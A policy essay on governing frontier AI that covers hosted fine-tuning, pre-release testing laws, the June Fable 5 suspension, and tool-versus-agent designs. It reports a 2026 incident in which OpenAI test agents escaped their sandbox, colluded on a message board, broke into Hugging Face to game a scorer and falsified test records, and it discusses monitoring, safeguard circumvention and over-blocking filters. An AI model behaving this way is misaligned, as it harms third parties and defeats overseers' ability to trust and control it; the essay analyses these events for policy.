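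Many customers who now download weights could use such a service instead. A business could teach a model its technical vocabulary, and a security team could train one to find and fix software flaws. In *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control and security*, Redwood Research, which had early access, expects the service to make some safety experiments on large models substantially easier. Redwood also sees a use for the design inside AI companies. If staff and AI agents can do their research through such an interface, fewer of them need direct access to the weights, which makes theft less likely.

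The approach suits very large models. Inkling has 975 billion weights, so most people who want to alter it have to rent computers anyway. They could learn and do almost as much using the developer's own service, though they might pay more if no other hosts competed with it.

Hosted fine-tuning carries more risk than a service that only answers questions, because a customer might train the safeguards away. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary training data sometimes weakens safeguards, so this can also happen by accident. But the host can test the altered model before anyone uses it and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

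A service of this kind cannot replace weights for offline or confidential work, and it is inadequate for research into a model's internals. Thinking Machines notes that researchers needed direct access to open weights to discover how shallow refusal training is. Its plan would give vetted researchers similar access to unpublished models, but the developer would decide who may look for faults in them. An independent body could do the vetting instead, much as managers of medical databases decide which scientists may use the records.

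Customers would also still depend on the host and its government. In a shutdown like Anthropic's in June 2026, someone who had spent months fine-tuning a hosted model could not use that work while the model was off.

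## Barring systems that have not been tested

Developers test their models for dangers before release, but the testing itself can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Several proposals to bar untested systems would not have covered that test, because they apply only once a company offers a model to the public.

### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find security flaws in software and exploit them. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its dataset servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious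 activity on 19 July, found signs the next day that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

Press reports give different numbers of agents because they count different things, and OpenAI's account gives no number. The best figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the makeshift message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The 1,200 that Chan and colleagues mention are the agents on the board, not all the agents in the test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says over a thousand agents hacked the company, which is too high. The Decoder's figure of 17,600 is the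 number of automated actions over two and a half days.

The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were stuck looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. They believed it checked how they had reached an answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

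OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. An alert on 27 June led staff to the same test, but they decided they did not need to stop it. OpenAI also had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

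The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. A law requiring tests before public release would not have applied to the prototype, and such a law would have required more tests of the kind that went wrong. To prevent another such breach, a rule has to cover how companies run their tests, including how well they isolate the model, whether anyone watches it and who is responsible for stopping a run.

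Rules like these would take almost nothing from the public, who do not use models that are still in testing. OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This monitoring takes computing and staff time, but the breach also led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

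### When review starts and who can refuse

The six main rules and proposals differ in when a review begins and what happens if it goes badly. Only the European powers are law. The White House accord is voluntary, and no legislature has passed any of the four bills.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Training or deploying a model above 10^26 operations | US Department of Energy and outside assessors | The department, if the developer does not take part | No deadline for finishing a review |
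| Sanders–Casar bill | A plan to develop advanced AI, then public deployment | A new federal department | The new department | Development stops until the department has rules |
| AB 1 (California) | Internal use or release of a frontier model | The developer, with state-assigned evaluators at the largest companies | California Office of Emergency Services | Assessment before first use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident | Nobody in advance | US Secretary of Homeland Security | Shutdown as soon as practicable |
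| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU | European Commission | European Commission | No approval needed before release |
| White House accord | A company's choice to sign | Auditors the company hires | The company | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of very large models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Publishing weights counts as deployment, so the requirements would also apply to open-weight models.

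The summary mentions no score that a model must reach, so the bill would bar untested models but might still allow a dangerous one that had been tested. Congress would decide on standards or licences later, using a plan due within 360 days. The duty to take part also covers developers who begin a training run above the threshold, so it might have applied to OpenAI's prototype. The bill has not left committee since Hawley introduced it.

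California's AB 1 would apply to a model earlier than a rule about release would, because its risk assessment comes before internal use. Newsweek reports that the state could also suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would also cover more companies than California's current law. Because the state would assign the evaluators, a company could not pick a lenient one.

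AB 1 still has a practical difficulty, because a company must run a model to assess it, and in July the danger arose during the assessment. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have pressed for a halt in May or June, but only if someone had told them about the message board, whose importance the company's incident leaders had not grasped. Few people have experience evaluating models, and News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes lawmakers as still learning about the job and its pitfalls. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California is applying its present law, that the state's choices will matter elsewhere too.

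Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires no testing. Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a large model would have to be able to shut it down, and would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The government could then order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The bill counts an event as an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could have argued that the July breach was part of a structured test, and the government could have answered that the test was no longer controlled once agents had left the sandbox. The draft is dated 13 July, the last day of the breach, so its drafters could not have had the case in mind. Congress could settle the matter by counting any harm outside the test environment as an incident.

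European law may have a similar gap. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. But some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

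The White House accord of 29 September depends on the companies' goodwill. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start before they know which standards to apply. Even so, an audit of internal controls could have caught OpenAI's failure to monitor its tests, which a test of the finished model would have missed.

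### Models that "can easily be modified"

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented in full on 23 September 2026, goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, and create a federal department to write the safety rules. Once the rules existed, developers would have to file plans before building a model and get approval before deploying it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

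People usually take "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability. The bill sets a lower bar. As summarised by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The summary does not specify which humans, how many tasks or how much work still counts as easy. The reach of the ban depends on the answers:

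| Human standard | Existing models the ban would probably reach |
|---|---|
| An average adult, on written tasks | The leading closed models and strong open ones such as Kimi K3 |
| A good employee, in most office work | None as sold, but perhaps Claude Fable 5.2 with better tools or further training |
| A leading expert, in nearly every field | None yet |

The middle row is the hardest to apply. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's tests, but a company might close the gap by changing only the software around the model, which is how the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its scores. If that counts as an easy modification, a regulator would have to judge every model by the best software anyone might soon write for it.

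Safeguards raise the same problem. Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations, but they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If Mythos 5 exceeded a legal limit on capability, Fable 5 would too, because Anthropic could turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5 by removing some filters. With an open-weight model, anyone could remove the safeguards. A clearer law would specify the test scores a model must stay below and the budget testers may spend on altering it, much as OpenAI set a budget for its attack on gpt-oss.

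The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify a system's own functions. Existing systems arguably show each of these. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might have the first, OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the records of their test, and SEAL writes its own training text. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but if these traits were read broadly, the ban would take away models that people already use. Most of the other proposals affect only future models. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

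### Lost medicine and broken promises

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected as soon as Sanders and Casar announced the bill. ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake", because more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that these benefits are already tangible, while many of the worst dangers remain speculative. He wants safety research and testing to continue while stronger models are developed, and expects China to keep developing AI regardless of what the United States does.

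Castro does not estimate the loss, which would differ greatly between the two parts of the bill. During a pause, medical researchers could keep using today's models, provided the definition did not cover those too, but they would wait longer for better ones. Under a permanent ban, they would lose any discoveries that only a superintelligent system could make, and nobody knows how many there are.

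The sponsors share some of the hope, and Casar told reporters he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But they argue that companies cannot be trusted to stop on their own, and Casar said that "cutting-edge AI technology is less regulated than the average food truck". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay development if a model outgrew their safeguards, and claims that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. It also says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach (11 days, by OpenAI's dates).

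Sanders's charge of broken promises is somewhat too strong, since OpenAI had already paused part of its training when he made it. But it paused only after its agents had broken into another company, which supports his view that voluntary promises take effect too late. The breach is also evidence against Castro's description of the dangers as speculative, at least for loss of control over agents. It is much weaker evidence that a future system could overthrow a government, the danger that would justify a permanent ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

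### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic's model Fable 5 without agreed tests or a set procedure. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. Before the release, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

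At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received the export order that led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The letter gave no details of the danger. Willison (2026) had a program querying Fable 5 every minute. He lost access at 9:59 that evening and got an error message with an instruction to use the older Opus 4.8 instead.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, including a Chinese open-weight one, so others could repeat the comparison. If the result is correct, the order removed only abilities that attackers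 could get elsewhere.

The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

For those 19 days, most users lost the difference in capability between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but security teams lost more. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and many of the companies with access were using it to look for flaws in their own systems. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the halt shortened the time defenders had before attackers made full use of such models. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the administration saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s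 AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

Some of the loss continued after the order ended. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and sends them to Opus 4.8.

The legal basis was new as well. The Commerce Department had long advised that using software over the internet, without receiving the software itself, was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented and notes that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by law and based on technical facts.

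The AI Kill Switch Act would provide more of a process. It defines the incidents that justify an order, requires a report to Congress and lets the company go to court. The Amazon report would probably not have met its definition, since nobody had died, no large sum was lost and Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown. But the government could not have used the Act to stop a model that had not yet caused an incident, even if it had good reason to think the model was dangerous.

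### What a test can show

A test can prove that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to, because someone may later find a better way to prompt it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it expected people to find ways around the model's safeguards despite thousands of hours of testing. A law that required safeguards that no one could get around would keep every current model off the market.

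Rare behaviour is especially hard to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses. The chance that 1,000 test runs turn up no example is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

so the model would probably pass. With a million uses a day, it would then do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day. Testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. They can afford that for short questions but hardly for tasks that take an agent several days. Monitoring a model after release is therefore a necessary addition to testing it beforehand.

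Results also depend on the conditions of the test. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computers when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Testing a model without these additions shows what it can do if its safeguards fail or someone removes them, while testing the complete product shows what customers will probably encounter. A regulator needs both results, and should not let a company use a test of the complete product to show what the model would do without its safeguards.

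Testing agents one at a time would also have missed much of the danger in July. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached goals a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined it. A company planning to run thousands of agents at once should therefore test them in large groups, which takes far more computing and much stronger isolation.

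Agents may even tamper with the record of a test. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained at least one falsified entry, showing a different command from the one the agent had run. The falsifications were small, and in the cases they saw were meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But such entries could still mislead an evaluator who reads only the record, so it has to be kept somewhere the model cannot access.

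Companies and governments have no common scale for deciding whether a test result is bad enough to stop a release. After the June dispute, Anthropic and several other companies began to draft one for methods of getting around safeguards. It would score each method on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon report would have scored low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same. Companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so a regulator would need to set the pass mark itself.

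### A fixed delay and an open-ended pause

If every new model has to wait three months for a review, the public is always three months behind. The delay stays at three months from one model to the next because developers can build the next model while the last one is under review. In a pause on development, by contrast, users fall further behind the longer the pause lasts, and they stay behind after it ends unless developers catch up.

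Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models implies that the frontier has been advancing by about 2 points a month on its capabilities index. At that rate, the public would fall behind by:

| Rule | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month review of every model | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| Pause on development | 12 points | 24 points | 48 points |

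If progress sped up, both losses would grow, but the loss from the review would still level off once the pace did.

This assumes that companies can use a new model themselves while regulators examine it. They would then have better AI than anyone else for three months, and their research would continue at full speed. A rule like AB 1 that applies before internal use would remove this advantage, but a long review would then slow work on every later model. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait does this on a small scale.

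An open-ended pause also makes planning difficult because nobody knows when it will end. The Sanders–Casar pause would last until Congress had created a department and the department had hired staff and written its rules. If the chance of finishing were 10% each month, the pause would last 10 months on average, but it would have a 28% chance of lasting more than a year and an 8% chance of lasting more than two. A hospital waiting for a better model could not tell whether to keep waiting or buy an older one. The uncertainty may be worth accepting if the danger is great enough, since a fixed date could arrive before anyone has made the models safe.

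A review can also turn into a pause if the regulator has no deadline. The summary of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives none, so a slow department could hold back a model indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it. If there is a deadline, the law must specify what happens when the regulator misses it. MIRI's draft treaty generally lets the developer go ahead. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown stands if the government has not answered an appeal within five days. Automatic approval limits what users can lose to delay, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through by default. Automatic refusal prevents that mistake but gives the agency little reason to hurry.

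Regulators could reduce the loss by giving some people access during the review. Under the exemption of 26 June, organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force. A law could allow such access from the first day of a review, so that people repairing software would not have to wait for the review to end.

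## Bounded services and tools in place of general agents

A system that does one fixed task is easier to test than a general agent, because testers know what inputs to expect and what the outputs should be. Several writers have argued that developers should build AI as many limited systems, and that people would still get most of the benefits. The idea is older than today's language models, so there is now some evidence on whether it is right.

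### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the classic case for limited systems in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He criticised the institute, now called MIRI, for assuming that advanced AI would act on its own. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. Tools and agents both first work out which action would best achieve a goal, but a tool shows the answer to a person, while an agent carries it out.

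Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate these two steps and leave out the second. A tool would have no reason to mislead anyone, because its instructions don't include bringing the result about. He also thought self-improvement doesn't require an agent. Engineers could improve a tool for a fixed number of rounds, or until it reached a set level of ability, and end up with a better tool.

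In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied that agents would displace tools. Gwern's first reason is economic: people want results rather than advice, and a person who approves every step becomes the bottleneck. As an invented example, if a program takes ten hours to do a task and a person takes one hour to check it, skipping the check saves 9% of the time. If a better program needs only one hour, skipping the check saves half. People also become less useful at checking as programs improve. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games.

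Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do everything a tool does by limiting itself to giving answers, so it should never do worse. It can also improve its answers by choosing which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and when to look something up. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend letting it act, since it is the most capable resource the person has.

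Events have mostly supported Gwern's economic argument. Code output at Anthropic began its eightfold rise only when Claude could run code, not just suggest it. The models also became more capable over the same period, so their freedom to act does not explain all of the rise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI write in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that companies build agents because agents make business sense and users want them.

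The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models get much of their knowledge from predicting text, which involves no action. But much recent progress has come from post-training, in which models act and learn from the results.

Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate the two steps. A language model produces text, and another program controls whether it runs as a command. But this separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, needed only a small program around an ordinary language model. A law that allowed tools and banned agents would therefore have to govern the software that customers write around a model, and it would be very hard to enforce for models with open weights.

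### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a design that allows agents with limited tasks. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a set task for a client within limits on time and computing power. One service might drive a car and another might design a spacecraft. Together, the services could do anything a single general system could, including developing new services.

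A service can have a fixed task and still know a great deal. Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system would do better if it understood history, chemistry and engineering, but its task would still be to turn a text in one language into a text in another. Drexler argues that such a system could know more than any person without seeking power or trying to preserve itself, because those pursuits would make it worse at translating.

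Drexler applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. He points out that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as devising training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and that none of them needs a system that can do everything. As services take over these tasks, research speeds up and produces better services for the same tasks. Stable systems can thus improve the technology recursively without rewriting themselves. This differs from the intelligence explosion that many writers since Good had imagined, in which one machine rewrites itself.

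### One round of improvement

Suppose a company wants a better translation service. In Drexler's scheme, a round of improvement would go roughly like this:

| Step | What the services do | Where people and fixed checks come in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Look for better algorithms, model designs and training methods, and add them to a shared stock of components | People set the aims, judge the results and monitor the flow of data and computing power, but need not approve each experiment |
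| 2. Request | Turn the company's wishes into a specification and ask about anything unclear | The company answers and refines its aims |
| 3. Building | Choose components, assemble a model and train it on translations | Developers limit the data, computing power and model size, and set a measure of quality |
| 4. Testing | Attack the model, look for faults and predict what people would object to | The model goes through tests before release, and people can review the findings |
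| 5. Use | Translate texts | The weights stay fixed, and people monitor the results |
| 6. Upgrade | Pool the experience of all copies and train a new version | The new version goes through the tests again |

The steps form a loop because the services that build models are made from the shared components. A better training method from step 1 can improve the service that does step 3, which then builds better research services for the next round.

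People play a large part in defining and testing applications, but they can stay out of the basic research. Drexler says that taking part in research can slow it down, but that people can guide and monitor it from outside without doing so. He accepts that this research could become fully recursive and very fast, but considers that manageable because a new algorithm need not affect the world until someone builds it into an application.

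The Hugging Face breach casts doubt on this, because the main model involved was a research prototype, not a product. The breach also weakens Drexler's argument that strong optimisation for a set task displaces unrelated activity, since the agents broke in to improve their scores on such a task.

Drexler also expected collusion among AI systems to be fragile and easy to disrupt, but OpenAI's agents readily worked together. He wanted diverse systems with different tasks to check one another, though, and these agents came from one company and were working on the same test. The breach is therefore better evidence that leaving out the separation he proposed is dangerous than that the separation is flawed.

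Companies have followed Drexler's route without adopting that separation. As he predicted, AI research has sped up because AI has taken over many of its tasks, not because one program rewrote itself. AlphaEvolve comes close to his scheme, since it has a separate evaluator and people set its goals. But Drexler also argued that general agents would offer "no compelling value" over services. Thousands of copies of a general model now do much of the work he had assigned to specialized systems, probably because training one broad model costs less than building a separate system for every task.

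Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents and that people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it.

### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent the development of AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that this combination poses the greatest danger. Autonomy means carrying out many-step tasks without much oversight. Generality means handling a wide range of tasks, including ones the system was not specifically trained for. Intelligence means performing at the level of a human expert. A self-driving car is strong in autonomy, GPT-4 in generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in intelligence.

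Aguirre thinks people can manage systems that lack at least one of these properties, though those with two need great care. A system with all three could replace people outright, and he doubts that anyone could control it. His rules become stricter as the properties combine:

| System | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use |
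| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The caps are 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running a system. Reaching the second cap would take roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Both caps would stay until countries agreed to lift them. Aguirre would build the limits into the chips, which could stop working unless they regularly received permission to run. Because regulation takes years, he would change liability law first. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless, while developers of weak, narrow or passive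 systems could remain under the ordinary rules.

His way of counting operations would also limit self-improvement. If one model writes training data for another, the first model's training counts towards the second model's total. Suppose each generation takes 4 × 10^26 operations and learns from data written by the one before. The total is 8 × 10^26 for the second generation and 1.2 × 10^27 for the third, which exceeds the cap although no single run came near it. But the count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the data, so a company could try to reset the total by having staff edit each batch. It could similarly satisfy a ban on improvement without human intervention by having a manager sign off.

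Aguirre says people "may lose surprisingly little" under these limits. Narrow systems already outperform people at many tasks, and AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought the models of the time could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth. Doctors and scientists could use strong tools that don't replace them. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer, "a real cost", but argues that people can still build more general systems later, once they know how to do so safely.

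The loss would probably be larger today than Aguirre's phrase suggests. He counts OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence, and treats a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it carry out long tasks alone. By those standards, today's leading models have all three properties once someone connects them to tools. They could stay in use only with safety guarantees that testing cannot currently provide. Aguirre also warns that pushing any one property very far tends to raise the others, so a developer trying to build a strong tool could end up with an agent.

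### A narrow tool in breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial shows how much a limited system can achieve. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it.

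Breast cancer screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers found at screening or within about two years, compared with 73.8% without it. False alarms were equally common with and without AI. Radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The effect on women's health is less certain than the effect on detection. Doctors found 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other, a 12% difference that could be due to chance. These figures and the detection rates imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI and 262 without. So the AI group had about 77 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have appeared later, while others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure how many lives the software saved.

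The software cannot act on its own or build other AI, and even MIRI's draft treaty would let hospitals keep using it. But a broad ban on AI that helps build AI could slow work on the next version if its programmers rely on coding models. Gwern's argument also applies here, because hospitals short of radiologists will be tempted to let the software clear low-risk images alone, which this trial did not test.

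### What general models added

General models have achieved something in mathematics that narrow tools had not. In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that can be pictured as a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The puzzle is to find out whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

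Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so 10 switches have 1,024 settings and a few hundred have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Under the hypothesis, no method could avoid this kind of growth. In the worst case, a puzzle with *n* switches would take any method at least about 2^(*δn*) steps, for some fixed *δ* above zero.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted the hypothesis. The model found a method whose running time grows roughly like

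exp(*n*/√log *n*)

according to Aaronson (2026), who studies the limits of computation. Because √log *n* keeps growing, this eventually falls below 2^(*δn*) however small *δ* is. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's announcement also included results in other areas of mathematics and in quantum physics, as Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, reports.

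The result adds to knowledge but does not make software faster. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's method tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the switches and rules), far more than any computer could hold. But researchers had relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their support.

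No narrow tool had produced this result in 27 years, but that does not prove none could have. Companies have probably spent far more on general models than on specialised systems for finding proofs.

The refutation is a stronger argument against *narrow* systems than against *bounded* ones. Proving a theorem, much like translation, is a set task. It takes deep knowledge, but the answer is a text that people or programs can check before anyone relies on it. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified OpenAI's result. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so he, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT prepared a clearer one.

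Under Aguirre's rules, a system that was general and expert but only answered questions would need registration, a safety case and audits, but would not face the strictest requirements. People could therefore still get results like this one if training stayed below the cap and regulators did not count long, unsupervised work on a proof as autonomy.

Limited systems could still provide most of the benefits if the limits apply to their tasks rather than their knowledge. The greatest loss would be in long, open-ended jobs such as programming, where much of the benefit comes from letting the system act.

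### Drexler's services under a ban

In Drexler's scheme, AI builds AI throughout, so some of the proposed bans would forbid much of it. Ban RSI's broad definition would cover the scheme even though many separate services share the work. A law against *self*-modification might not cover it at all, because each service could leave its own weights and goals alone while the collection improved as fast as the machine Good imagined. A ban on improvement without human intervention would apply only if monitoring the basic research from outside doesn't count as intervening.

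Aguirre cites Drexler's model as a way to combine limited components into a capable whole under human control, but he would forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously. The two positions are compatible if services build applications such as translators while people keep control of research into better AI.

A law could draw that line by leaving application services alone and requiring a person's approval before a new component goes into any service that builds AI. Patients and translators would lose little at first, though later improvements would reach them more slowly. AI research would slow somewhat, since Drexler's scheme is fast partly because nobody has to approve each step. A two-day review would add little to a two-month round of research, but it would make a one-day round three times as long. The law would also be hard to enforce when the same general model can do both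 kinds of work.

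## Scientist AI, a design that predicts but does not act

Aguirre would keep people in control by never combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could be both general and more intelligent than any person but would have no goals. This design, Scientist AI, explains data and estimates probabilities, and people or other programs decide what to do with the answers.

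They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (favouring one outcome over another). A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to return answers.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The governments of Canada and Germany have since provided CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

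### The world model and the inference machine

The world model generates theories that could explain the data. Each theory describes causes and effects in ordinary language, mathematics or code. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and is short. Each extra bit of length halves its starting weight. The inference machine is a neural network that answers questions by drawing on all the theories in proportion to their weights.

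Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works often takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. Once a world model has the rules, it can generate as many practice games as the network needs. The same approach could let an inference machine learn from far less real data than today's language models use.

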